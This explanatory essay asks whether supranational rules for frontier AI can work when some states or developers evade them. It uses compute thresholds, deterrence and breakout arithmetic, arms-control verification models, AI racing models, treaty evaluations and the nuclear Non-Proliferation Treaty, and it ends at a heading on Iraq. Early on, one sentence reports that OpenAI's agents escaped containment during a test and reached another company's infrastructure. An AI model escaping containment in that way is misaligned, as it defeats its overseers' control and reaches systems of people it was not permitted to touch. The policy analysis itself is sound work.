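# Can supranational rules for frontier AI work, and are they worth having, if some actors evade them?

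## Frontier AI, supranational rules and the ways of evading them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Unlike programs built for one job, such as reading X-rays or playing chess, a single frontier system can write software, draft contracts and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A system that was at the frontier two years ago may be ordinary now.

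Very few companies build such systems, mainly because of the cost. The best known belong to the American groups OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. *Global tug of war over AI rules* (Chee, Koh and Lee, 2026) places most frontier work in the United States. In The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, a defence and technology adviser counts China as the only other country with genuine frontier capability. A rule for frontier AI would therefore apply to few companies, nearly all of them under two governments. Having so few companies to monitor makes compliance easier to check, but the two governments are rivals, which makes the rule harder to agree on.

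The case for supranational rules starts from the fact that AI services cross borders, while most laws apply only within one country. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out that a company can build a system in one country, host it in another and sell it everywhere, under different rules in each place. Failures can also spread from one company to another. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) escaped containment and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models. The usual objection to a common rule is that someone will always evade it, so it will restrain only those who were already careful. The strength of this objection depends on what the rule restricts, who makes it and how actors evade it.

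Since September 2026 the US government has used "super intelligence", or SI, for what nearly everyone else calls AI. Researchers use "superintelligence" more narrowly, for AI well beyond human ability at nearly all mental tasks, and people who want to ban superintelligence usually use the word in this narrower sense.

### What a rule could act on

Four inputs and products matter: chips, compute, skilled staff and finished models.

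Chips are the specialised processors that do the calculation. They are physical objects with serial numbers, and a frontier data centre holds tens of thousands of them. Few firms can design or manufacture the best ones. A government can therefore restrict who buys them.

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. A rule on compute differs from a rule on chips because the user and the chips can be in different countries. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US Commerce Department moved to close this gap in November 2026 with curbs on chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power.

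The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. To train a model, a developer runs a large body of text through it and adjusts the numbers inside the model, its parameters, so that its predictions improve. A common rule of thumb puts the cost at six operations per parameter for each token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text:

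6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

An Nvidia H100, the chip that analysts use as a yardstick, can do roughly 10^15 operations a second, and in practice perhaps 40% of that. One H100 would need about 2,850 years for the job. Sixteen thousand of them would need a little over two months. (Analysts state the size of a data centre in H100-equivalents for this reason: the unit lets them add up chips of different makes.)

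A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP, which the training run above would exceed more than three times over. Such thresholds appeal to regulators because a developer can work out the compute before training begins, whereas nobody knows for certain what a model will be able to do until it exists. But compute is only a stand-in for ability. Engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so more capable models gradually fall below a fixed threshold. Developers can also get better results from a finished model by using more compute each time it runs, which a training threshold doesn't count. The adviser in The Indian Express prefers capability thresholds, agreed between states, which would trigger tests before release. These are closer to what people worry about, but somebody has to measure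 the capability, which can only be done once the model exists.

Skilled staff are a less promising target for regulation. A few thousand people know how to run a frontier training project, and a state can limit whom they work for, but they take their knowledge with them when they move, and inspectors cannot count it.

The last place to intervene is the finished model, and much depends on how the company supplies it. A company that keeps the model on its own servers can switch it off. Biometric Update reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to shut foreigners out of two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days. But if a developer publishes the weights, the file of parameters that makes up the model, anyone can download them and nobody can recall them. Several Chinese developers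 do this, and applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America already run on their models. Those copies are beyond the reach of any regime that governs only Western companies.

### National, international, supranational

Under national law, the familiar case, one country makes the rules and enforces them on its own territory and on companies that do business there. Some American states have also passed laws. Tam's overview for businesses, *United States*, lists California's law on frontier AI, in effect since January 2026, and a New York law that takes effect in January 2027.

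An international agreement is a rule that states adopt among themselves and carry out through their own law. The treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons are examples. Each state decides whether to join, and the agreement reaches a company only if that company's government requires the company to comply. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) calls for urgent international legal efforts on AI. If those efforts produced anything binding, it would most likely be an agreement of this type.

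A body above the state makes and enforces a supranational rule, which binds within the member states. The European Union is the main working example because its members have given law-making power to common institutions. An EU regulation applies to companies in all 27 countries without each national parliament having to pass it. A majority of governments can usually outvote one that opposes a proposal, and the EU's own court makes the final decision on what the text means. The AI Act came into force in 2024 on this basis. Chee and colleagues list its enforcers as the European Commission's AI Office, the European Data Protection Supervisor and authorities that the member states designate, so enforcement is still partly national.

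For AI, the United Nations doesn't belong in the same category. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* that all 193 member states adopted the Global Digital Compact in 2024, and that the General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2025. These commit states to cooperate, gather evidence and talk, but none of them gives a UN official the power to tell a developer to stop.

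People often use "supranational" for both treaties and EU-style law, but the difference matters for evasion. A government that never joins a treaty, or leaves it, has no obligations under it. An EU member can escape the AI Act only by leaving the EU, and its companies would still have to comply with the Act whenever they sold into the EU.

### From incident reports to a halt

Proposed rules for frontier AI range from very mild to drastic. Here, a rule's strength means how much it restricts, regardless of whether it is binding, so a legal duty to fill in a form is binding but weak.

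Incident reporting is the mildest kind of rule, because developers may build what they like but must report serious failures. California's law already requires large developers to report critical incidents. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* describes a voluntary international version, a France-led declaration under which governments and companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, would set up early warnings for "serious cyber and AI control incidents".

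Common testing standards would go further by requiring developers to test their models for dangerous abilities using an agreed method, ideally with outsiders checking the results. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, plans to publish proposed international technical standards, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. A common standard makes it possible to compare models, but it doesn't stop a developer from releasing one that does badly unless a bad result has consequences.

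Licensing would require a developer to get a regulator's permission before training or releasing a model above a set threshold, and the regulator could refuse. Some people who want prevention think this goes too far. Federico Fusco, a scholar at Alfaisal University, would not require a licence. According to Biometric Update's summary of his paper, he would have developers notify a regulator in confidence, assess and reduce the risk, and restrict access to models with serious cyber capability.

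The strictest rules are a cap and a halt. A cap limits how much compute anyone may use in a training run. A halt forbids further frontier development, for a time or until certain conditions hold. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, wants Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban artificial superintelligence, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. Pacing is milder and deliberately slows the advance without stopping it. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, argued in September 2026 for pacing so that safety work and independent oversight could catch up.

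Stronger rules require more verification, which is how parties to a rule make sure that the others keep it. To learn of incidents through mandatory reports, a regulator depends mostly on honest developers and occasional whistleblowers. To enforce a cap, it has to know roughly where the world's large stocks of chips are and what their owners do with them. The proposal in The Indian Express follows this logic. It would have everyone report, but would limit inspections to the most capable systems. These inspections would be modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks civilian nuclear sites.

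As of December 2026, no binding global rule on frontier AI exists, and the EU's AI Act is the only supranational law. The United States and China have opened a dialogue in which they expect to exchange testing practices and alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue does not limit what either country may develop.

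### Five forms of evasion

Evasion here means escaping a rule's purpose, legally or illegally. It takes five forms.

- Staying outside. A state never joins, and remains what lawyers call a non-party. The United States, Russia and China have never joined the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel landmines.
- Secret cheating. A party accepts the rule in public and breaks it in private. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and cut the pollution only while the test lasted.
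- Relocation. The activity moves to where the rule doesn't reach. During Prohibition, ships took Americans just beyond territorial waters so that they could drink. The rental of chips in a third country is a close analogue.
- Compliance in letter only. The evader meets the wording and defeats the point. When Britain taxed houses by the number of their windows, owners bricked some up. An AI developer could plan a training run to end just under a compute threshold.
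- Withdrawal. A party leaves, usually after the notice that the treaty prescribes, and then does what it had promised not to do. Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling.

A remedy for one of these kinds of evasion may do nothing for another. Better inspection helps against secret cheating, but not against a state that never signed or one that gives notice and openly withdraws. Only some advantage of membership, or some disadvantage of being outside, will help with those states. Countering relocation requires more members, or a rule tied to something the evader can't do without, such as a market or a supply of chips. Compliance with only the letter of the rules is largely a drafting problem, though it is hard to fix where the technology changes faster than the text.

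### Feasibility and desirability

Arguments about rules for AI often conflate feasibility with desirability. A rule is feasible if it would change what developers do, and desirable if that change would be good once all the drawbacks are counted, including useful systems that are delayed or never arrive and the powers governments would gain to enforce the rule.

Many of the disputes in 2026 are about whether rules for frontier AI are feasible, and many are about whether they are desirable. On feasibility, Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that limits on the development of frontier AI can be verified and independently audited. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that an agreement without enforcement or regulators to follow it up "will never work". Donald Trump objects to the rules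 themselves. VOA reports that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" because he thinks rules could destroy the technology's potential. Perfect verification wouldn't answer his objection, because in his view a rule that everyone obeyed would do the most damage.

Governments may not adopt a rule in the first place. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) is pessimistic, suggesting that rapid progress towards global governance may become politically possible only in a crisis. That may well be right, but what a rule would do once in place is a separate question.

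Feasibility is also a matter of degree. Speed limits slow traffic even though plenty of drivers break them. The comparison is less than reassuring for frontier AI because one developer outside the rules, unlike one speeding driver, might undo the benefit of everyone else's caution. It might do so by building the dangerous system that the others had agreed not to build, or by making them so afraid of this that they abandon the rules.

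## The argument that evasion defeats rules

The argument from evasion contains two claims. The futility claim is that a rule is useless if some developers evade it, because somebody beyond its reach will build the dangerous system anyway. The handicap claim is that the rule does harm, because it slows only the developers who obey and so gives the lead to those who don't. Either claim can be true without the other. A rule that everybody ignores is futile but handicaps nobody. A rule can also make most developers safer and still do harm, if it misses the least safe developer and that developer takes the lead.

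Politicians mostly make the handicap claim. According to Alliancy's *La course mondiale à l'IA défie les tentatives de régulation*, Donald Trump rejected an American slowdown that might benefit Beijing, saying "Whoever wins AI wins". The article also makes the general point that a rule strict enough to slow those who respect it can become an advantage for those who stay outside it. In October 2026 Mint summarised the sceptics' case against a pause, which is that regulation is unlikely to work and that even a feasible pause would not last, because the United States and China are each desperately afraid of falling behind.

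*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, a forum essay from 2026, develops the futility claim in more detail. Its author takes the danger of superintelligence seriously but thinks that no rational government can pause. The argument starts from the folk theorem, a result in game theory that selfish players can sustain cooperation if they expect to keep dealing with each other, because a player who cheats today loses the benefits of cooperation later. A race to superintelligence might end those dealings. Past some level of capability, the leader would improve faster than anyone could follow, the others would give in, and nobody could then punish the winner for cheating.

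The essay overstates this. It holds that the folk theorem needs a positive chance that the game goes on forever, which a steady 3% chance per year of somebody crossing the line would rule out. But cooperation can survive in a game that is certain to end some day, as long as the players always expect enough further play. The real difficulty, which the essay mentions in a footnote, is that a player ends this game by choice, not at random, and wins by doing so.

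The essay next argues that cheating would be hard to detect. If a country used a nuclear weapon, everyone would know within minutes, but a research programme about to cross the line can look just like ordinary AI development, or even safety research. A government therefore can't estimate the chance that a rival is cheating, so the essay applies minimax regret, a method that doesn't need probabilities and picks the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest. A government that pauses while a rival secretly wins will regret it permanently, whereas one that is caught cheating suffers a finite penalty, such as sanctions or air strikes. On this reasoning it cheats, and so does everyone else who reasons the same way. In the discussion under the essay, the author adds that the defectors will probably be the most reckless actors, since they are the most willing to cut corners. If so, evasion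 would also mean that the rule puts more careful actors at a disadvantage.

### When cheating stops paying

Consider a government that is thinking about a covert project, meaning forbidden development that it hides from those who verify. Let p be the chance that the other parties detect the project in time to stop it, G the gain if they don't, and L the loss if they do. On average the project brings

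(1 − p)G − pL

which is negative when

p > G / (G + L)

The same calculation applies to tram passengers. If the fare is 3 euros and the fine is 60, G/(G + L) is 3/63, so fare-dodgers lose money on average when inspectors check one ride in twenty. With G = 100 and L = 60, the figure is 100/160, and cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds 0.625. Verifiers who would catch two cheats in three are enough to deter cheating. To that extent the futility claim is wrong, because a rule can deter evasion even when inspection is far from perfect.

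The strongest part of the futility claim, however, is that penalties may not keep pace with a growing prize. With G = 10,000 and the same penalty, p has to exceed 0.994. To bring the required chance back to 0.625, the other parties would have to raise the penalty to 6,000, and they may have no way to hurt a large country that much. The harm from sanctions and even military strikes has some upper limit, but a government that expects superintelligence to bring lasting dominance may see no limit to the value of winning.

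Whether evading the rules is worthwhile depends on what the would-be cheat believes about the danger. A reader who answered the essay pointed out that the defector may lose too, if the system it builds escapes everyone's control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the defector values success at 10,000 and counts a catastrophe as a loss of 50,000, and that the chance of catastrophe is 20%. Then the project is worth 0.8 × 10,000 − 0.2 × 50,000, or −2,000, and the defector has reason to stop even if nobody threatens it. At a 10% chance the project is worth +4,000, so the defector has reason to go ahead. The reader added that the danger may shrink during a pause, as researchers learn to build such systems safely, which gives even a selfish government a reason to wait. The essayist accepted that defecting is then a gamble but kept the conclusion, partly because outsiders can't tell whether a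 rival is using its computers for safety work or to defect. I think the reader is right about governments that share the fear of losing control. The argument doesn't apply to a developer who is sure that its own methods are safe.

### Detection against breakout

The deterrence formula assumes that detection deprives the cheat of G. That is true only if the other parties find the project and stop it before it succeeds. Breakout time is the time a violator needs, from its first breach, to obtain what the rule forbids. The rule holds against a very large prize if

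detection time + response time < breakout time

As an invented example, suppose a covert project would take 12 months, inspectors would notice it after 5, and governments would need another 4 to agree on a response and carry it out. Governments would then stop the project 3 months before it finished, and the size of the prize would make no difference because the cheat would never get it. Now suppose better training methods shorten the project to 8 months. Inspectors still notice it after 5, but the response comes a month too late, and it may also be too weak if the cheat can use its new system to resist punishment.

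Safe makers similarly rate a safe by how many minutes it resists a burglar's tools, since it only has to hold until somebody comes. The equivalent for an AI rule is to keep everyone far enough from the forbidden system that others have time to respond to a violation. If states may hold huge stocks of chips and only have to stop short of a certain training run, a violator could finish that run within weeks. The reader who answered the essay suggested a painful but simple alternative, in which nobody builds the most advanced chip factories or giant data centres. A cheat would have to build them first, which takes years and is hard to hide. The essayist answered that a better algorithm might make up for the missing chips, leaving inspectors with nothing to see.

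If a state withdraws openly or never joined, the others need no time to detect it, so the outcome depends on how fast they can respond and how far the state is from building the AI that the rules restrict.

### Inspections that reveal too much

If inspection can make cheating unprofitable, why don't governments simply accept enough of it? Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, blame what inspectors learn besides the thing they came to check. In their model one state could arm itself and another watches. In each round the watching state either takes a costly step, such as war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own, or it offers a settlement. The other state then decides whether to admit monitoring and whether to work secretly on weapons. With some subscripts left out, it has no reason to cheat if

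δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here λ is the chance that one round of secret work succeeds, and τ is the chance that the monitors notice work that hasn't succeeded yet. Success is visible to everyone, so the term in square brackets is the total chance that the cheating comes to light. S is the surplus that the deal creates by sparing both sides a war or an arms race, and the cheat stands to lose it. On the right, W is the value of the cheat's position once armed, V is the value of its position under punishment, and k is the cost of the secret work. The factor δ, slightly below 1, discounts next round's payoffs.

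The inequality is a fuller version of the deterrence condition, and some of its consequences carry over to AI. The faster a secret programme can succeed, the closer the monitoring has to be. A limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because the first bomb changes the balance more than the hundred-and-first. By the same reasoning, pacing AI development should be easier to police than halting it, because a cheat would gain less over rivals who are still advancing.

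Coe and Vaynman also reach a result that contradicts the futility claim. In their model, if inspections don't reduce a state's security, some deal is always possible, however great the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a state learns of a breach at once and responds as fast as it would have without a deal. Signing therefore leaves it no worse off, and both sides save the cost of arming until a breach occurs. The state doesn't need to trust the other side, because the other side's intentions don't matter in the model once monitoring is good enough. This answers Trachtenberg (2025), who argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that meaningful agreements are impossible because China and Russia don't want the stability that the United States wants.

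I would apply this result to AI with some care, because the watching state in the basic model gives up nothing. Coe and Vaynman report similar results where both sides can arm, but a country that halted its frontier work for three years might lose staff and momentum, and would then respond more slowly than one that had never stopped.

In practice, inspections do reduce the inspected state's security, which makes deals rare. Inspectors who visit a base to look for forbidden weapons also learn how to attack it. Monitoring has to reveal enough to assure the watching state, but not so much that it would rather exploit what it has learned. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both requirements. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein's government expected the Americans to use them to overthrow it. Between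 the world wars, the great powers limited battleships and other capital ships, which their spies could count, but failed to limit armies and aircraft, which would have required inspections.

The model also suggests that the problem is most severe where the forbidden thing is small, quick to make and similar to civilian products, and where it sits next to other secrets. Frontier data centres are large, few and often in private hands, much like uranium enrichment plants, which Coe and Vaynman count among the easier things to inspect. But data centres also hold companies' model weights and methods, which rivals want. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work alongside staff at labs and data centres, examine the hardware and question employees about their projects. Inspectors with that much access would find most cheating, but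 they would also learn much of what a competitor wants to know.

Better technology doesn't necessarily help, because tools that improve monitoring can also improve espionage, as *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out. A tool that answers one question and reveals nothing else would help. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* describes a scheme of this kind, with narrow-purpose checking devices in data centres and a jointly verified facility that runs computations without exposing private data. It says such checks on data-centre AI are possible within a few years, given serious effort, but that checking some other AI activities faces both technical and political barriers.

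### A careful developer and a reckless one

The handicap claim needs different arithmetic, because it concerns who gets there first. All the figures in this example are invented. Two developers are racing to build a very powerful system. If the careful one is first, the chance of catastrophe is 5%. If the reckless one is first, it is 20%. Without any rule, the careful developer is first with 90% probability and the reckless one with 10%, so the total risk is

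0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%

Now suppose a rule binds the careful developer but not the reckless one. The extra testing cuts the careful developer's risk from 5% to 2%, but it takes time, so the reckless developer's chance of being first rises to q. The total risk becomes 2% × (1 − q) + 20% × q, or 2% + 18% × q.

| Reckless developer's chance of being first under the rule | Total risk of catastrophe |
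|---|---|
| 10% | 3.8% |
| 20% | 5.6% |
| 25% | 6.5% |
| 40% | 9.2% |
| 60% | 12.8% |

The rule makes everyone safer as long as q stays below 25%, even if it doubles the reckless developer's chances. Above 25%, the handicap claim is correct and the world would be better off without the rule.

The break-even value of q depends on the assumptions. If the reckless developer's risk is 50% instead of 20%, it falls to about 16%, so the riskier the reckless developer is, the less of its lead a careful developer can lose before the rule does more harm than good. If the rule cuts the careful developer's risk only to 3%, the break-even value is about 21%. But if the rule also lowers the reckless developer's risk to 15%, for example because customers start to demand the same tests, the break-even value rises to 35%.

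How far a rule would move q depends on the careful developer's lead, and estimates of how fast China would catch up with the United States differ widely. *America First*, a 2026 essay, points out that the supposed need for worldwide coordination rests on the premise that China might overtake the United States. It starts from the claim that only one country can produce a frontier model, and asks whether the United States could therefore set the technology's pace alone.

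Most supporters of a pause don't ask for a unilateral one. In the dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, the opponent keeps objecting to a unilateral pause by the United States, even though the supporter keeps explaining that the plan doesn't include one. A rule that bound both developers in the example would leave q roughly where it was and reduce the risk from each, so the handicap claim would apply only if one of them cheated. PauseAI's *The Feasibility of a Pause* adds that such a rule needs few signatories, because a ban in the United States, or even in California alone, would stop work on the most advanced models. That may be true on the day the ban begins, but the work could have moved elsewhere five years later.

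The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* addresses a coordinated slowdown at the frontier that starts when developers reach agreed risk thresholds. It objects that the world may no longer have the political capacity to stop. That is a doubt about whether governments would adopt the rule, so it doesn't support the argument from evasion.

### How rivals change each other's precautions

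In the example, each developer's risk does not depend on what the other does. In a real race, fear of losing makes developers take fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with n teams. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

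Take the case in which no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that trims its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth s × e, so the gain is εse/μ. Against this, the team would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, at a cost of ε/n. The two balance at

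s = μ / (en)

or at full safety if that fraction is 1 or more. With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams settle at a safety of one half, which means a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams settle at one fifth, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If two teams halve their enmity, they take every precaution and the risk disappears.

These percentages are not a forecast, because the model has a single finish line, no regulator and no penalties, and nobody has tested it against real developers. Still, it shows how a rule can do good without reaching everyone, since even developers outside it have fewer rivals to fear and less reason to skimp on precautions. It also shows why evasion can spread, since parties that suspect a secret competitor have a reason to cut their own precautions, whether or not the competitor exists.

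In the model, the chance of disaster at μ = 1 rises from 50% to 67% if two fully hostile teams each learn their own capability, or if both learn everything. Armstrong and colleagues find that complete ignorance is always safest, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a clear reason to take risks. This is a second reason to keep AI inspections narrow, so that they confirm a rival is keeping the rule without disclosing how far along it is.

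Enmity also lowers the limit in the careful-and-reckless example. The limit is 25% if people mind only the catastrophe. But if the careful developer's government considers a rival's success equally bad, it wants its own developer to come first without a catastrophe. Without the rule, the probability of that outcome is 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%. Under the rule, it is 0.98 × (1 − q), which is higher only if q is below about 13%. If q is between 13% and 25%, the rule lowers the world's risk of catastrophe, but that government still has reason to refuse it. People probably disagree about the handicap claim partly because they count different outcomes as losing.

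### Whether high compliance means anything

States keep most of the treaties they sign. In the early 1990s, the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes thought that punishment had played little part in this record and that most breaches were not deliberate. They attributed breaches to ambiguous treaties, states' lack of means to carry them out, and economic changes that governments can't control. They favoured better ways of settling disputes, technical and financial help, and transparency. They considered sanctions costly and of doubtful legitimacy, since only major powers can impose them alone. If they are right, the argument from evasion exaggerates how much states want to evade.

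In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept the compliance record but dispute what it means. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts at home and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, counts few mistakes in either place, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She has overlooked that her orchestras now play easier pieces. Governments similarly choose which treaties to sign, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

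They measure difficulty by depth, the extent to which a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model of a tariff agreement, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. A treaty that cuts them by 5% holds if the victim of a breach retaliates for two periods. Even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut deeper than about 37%. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the punishment must also grow to hurt the violator at least as much as it could gain by cheating.

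I find this more convincing than the optimistic reading, at least for strict rules. A duty to report serious AI incidents requires little extra from a developer that already investigates them, and Chayes and Chayes may be right that most failures to report would come from confusion about what counts. A halt would require about as large a change in behavior as any rule could, so good compliance with incident reporting would be poor evidence that developers would comply with a halt.

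Even a sharp difference in behavior between a treaty's members and non-members may not show that the treaty caused it. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) examines Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) treaty, under which states promise not to restrict payments abroad for trade and other current business. The data cover up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. States that had signed Article VIII imposed restrictions in 26% of the yearly observations, compared with 76% for the others. Beth Simmons had earlier controlled for measurable differences between the two groups and still found signatories up to 27% less likely to impose restrictions.

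But von Stein also looked at the years before signature. Among states that were about to sign, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% over roughly four years, so they were already behaving like signatories. This was partly because the IMF urged members to remove their restrictions before signing. Once von Stein allowed for causes that can't be measured, such as a government's commitment to liberal economic policy, signing seemed to have little effect of its own, because most of the states that signed were going to comply anyway.

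*The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), a reply in defence of Simmons's findings, disputes the critic's statistical method and argues that a treaty can both select willing states and hold them to their promise later. States may also have lifted their restrictions so that they could sign, in which case the treaty influenced them before it bound them. Statistical work on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, like that on the IMF, has difficulty separating the two effects, since a state that never wanted the bomb gives up nothing by signing.

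### What evaluations of treaties have found

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) pooled other researchers' quantitative evaluations of treaties among more than two countries. Steven Hoffman describes the ten-year project in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. His team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 evaluations. Only about 82 of these gave enough detail to combine, and they covered 53 treaties, according to his co-author Mathieu Poirier in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work*. More than 250,000 treaties exist. The team had published its plan to compare treaties by policy area and by enforcement beforehand, in *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, so it didn't choose these comparisons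 after seeing the results.

Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect on average, and a few seemed to do harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including an association with increased child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest in their policy brief, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them.

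Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty's bodies, was the only design feature linked to better results. Provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. This fits the deterrence condition, though it seems to count against inspection. If a cheat loses nothing when detected, L is zero and G/(G + L) equals 1, so nothing short of certain detection will deter anyone.

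There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on these results. To put very different outcomes on one scale, the team used Z-statistics, which measure how clearly an effect stands out from chance. A small effect measured on a lot of data can therefore score higher than a large effect measured on little. Poirier and Hoffman themselves say that many treaties without a proven effect may simply lack rigorous study. The finding on enforcement could also reflect selection, if states accept sanctions mainly in treaties they mean to keep.

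The review's results on timing also have two possible explanations. Studies that measured change from signature found the largest effects, those that measured it from ratification found much smaller ones, and those that measured it from entry into force found none. Hoffman infers that treaties work more by changing attitudes during negotiations than by legal force. It could equally be that states sign when they are already changing, as von Stein found at the IMF.

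We can't tell from this evidence how an agreement on frontier AI would perform. There is no such agreement to evaluate, and the methods depend on large samples, which aren't available for AI. Von Stein had 3,100 yearly observations of states, while a rule for frontier AI would mainly concern two governments and a handful of companies. If the rule worked, it would prevent a catastrophe, and researchers would have no data on an event that didn't happen.

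The reviewers' averages are also the wrong measure for rules on superintelligence. When one state breaks a treaty on child labour, children elsewhere still benefit from the others' compliance, so the average effect across states is a fair test. With superintelligence, a single violator could undo everything the others had achieved, however good the average. Averages could also make a useful rule look like a failure, for example if it slowed one reckless developer by two years but changed nothing in a hundred countries with no frontier developers.

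## Nuclear weapons: the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its evaders

In 1946 the United States proposed putting the dangerous parts of atomic energy under a supranational body. The plan came from a committee chaired by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state. The committee's consultants, led by David Lilienthal and strongly influenced by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, wrote the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

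The consultants did not believe inspection alone would work. If every country could run its own uranium plants for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to judge what each government intended to do with the product. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium mines and own and run every plant able to make bomb material. Countries could still use isotopes in medicine and operate small research reactors under licence. Any dangerous plant run by a country would then be a violation, whatever its stated purpose, so inspectors would only have to find it. The Authority would also spread its plants among many countries. A government could seize the plants on its own soil, but everyone would see it happen, and the government would still need about a year to produce bombs.

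Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as negotiator, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. He added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape punishment. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones within three months, then settle the controls afterwards.

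Each plan required one government to take its greatest risk first. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have given up their bombs before anyone could check the Soviet Union. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union, which was secretly working on a bomb but had none yet, would have opened its territory to foreign inspectors while the Americans still had their bombs. It would also have lost its veto over punishment for violations, leaving that decision to a Security Council in which Washington could usually count on a majority. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could go no further without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

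### What the treaty exchanges, and how inspectors check it

The treaty that states eventually accepted, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), leaves the plants in national hands. It entered into force in 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had tested before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They promise to pursue disarmament. All other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear work. In return, they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and expect help with it.

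The inspections, which the IAEA calls safeguards, start with a state declaring what nuclear material it has and where it keeps it. Each plant also keeps accounts of its material. In an invented example, a fuel plant starts the year with 10,000 kg of uranium, receives 5,000 and ships 4,900. It should have 10,100 kg left. If inspectors measure 10,090, then 10 kg are unaccounted for. Somebody may have diverted them, but some uranium always sticks in the pipes, and a 0.1% error in the scales would explain the whole gap. So inspectors also count and weigh items themselves, take samples, and leave seals and cameras to cover the time between visits.

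IAEA inspections aim to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of nuclear material, roughly enough that a bomb can't be ruled out, early enough for others to act. How often inspectors come therefore depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. The IAEA aims to detect a diversion within about a month for the most sensitive material, and within a year for low-enriched uranium, the ordinary fuel of power stations. But it doesn't control the response. It can report a violator to the UN Security Council, and ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) explains that a binding decision there needs nine votes and no veto.

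### Iraq: hidden beside the inspected buildings

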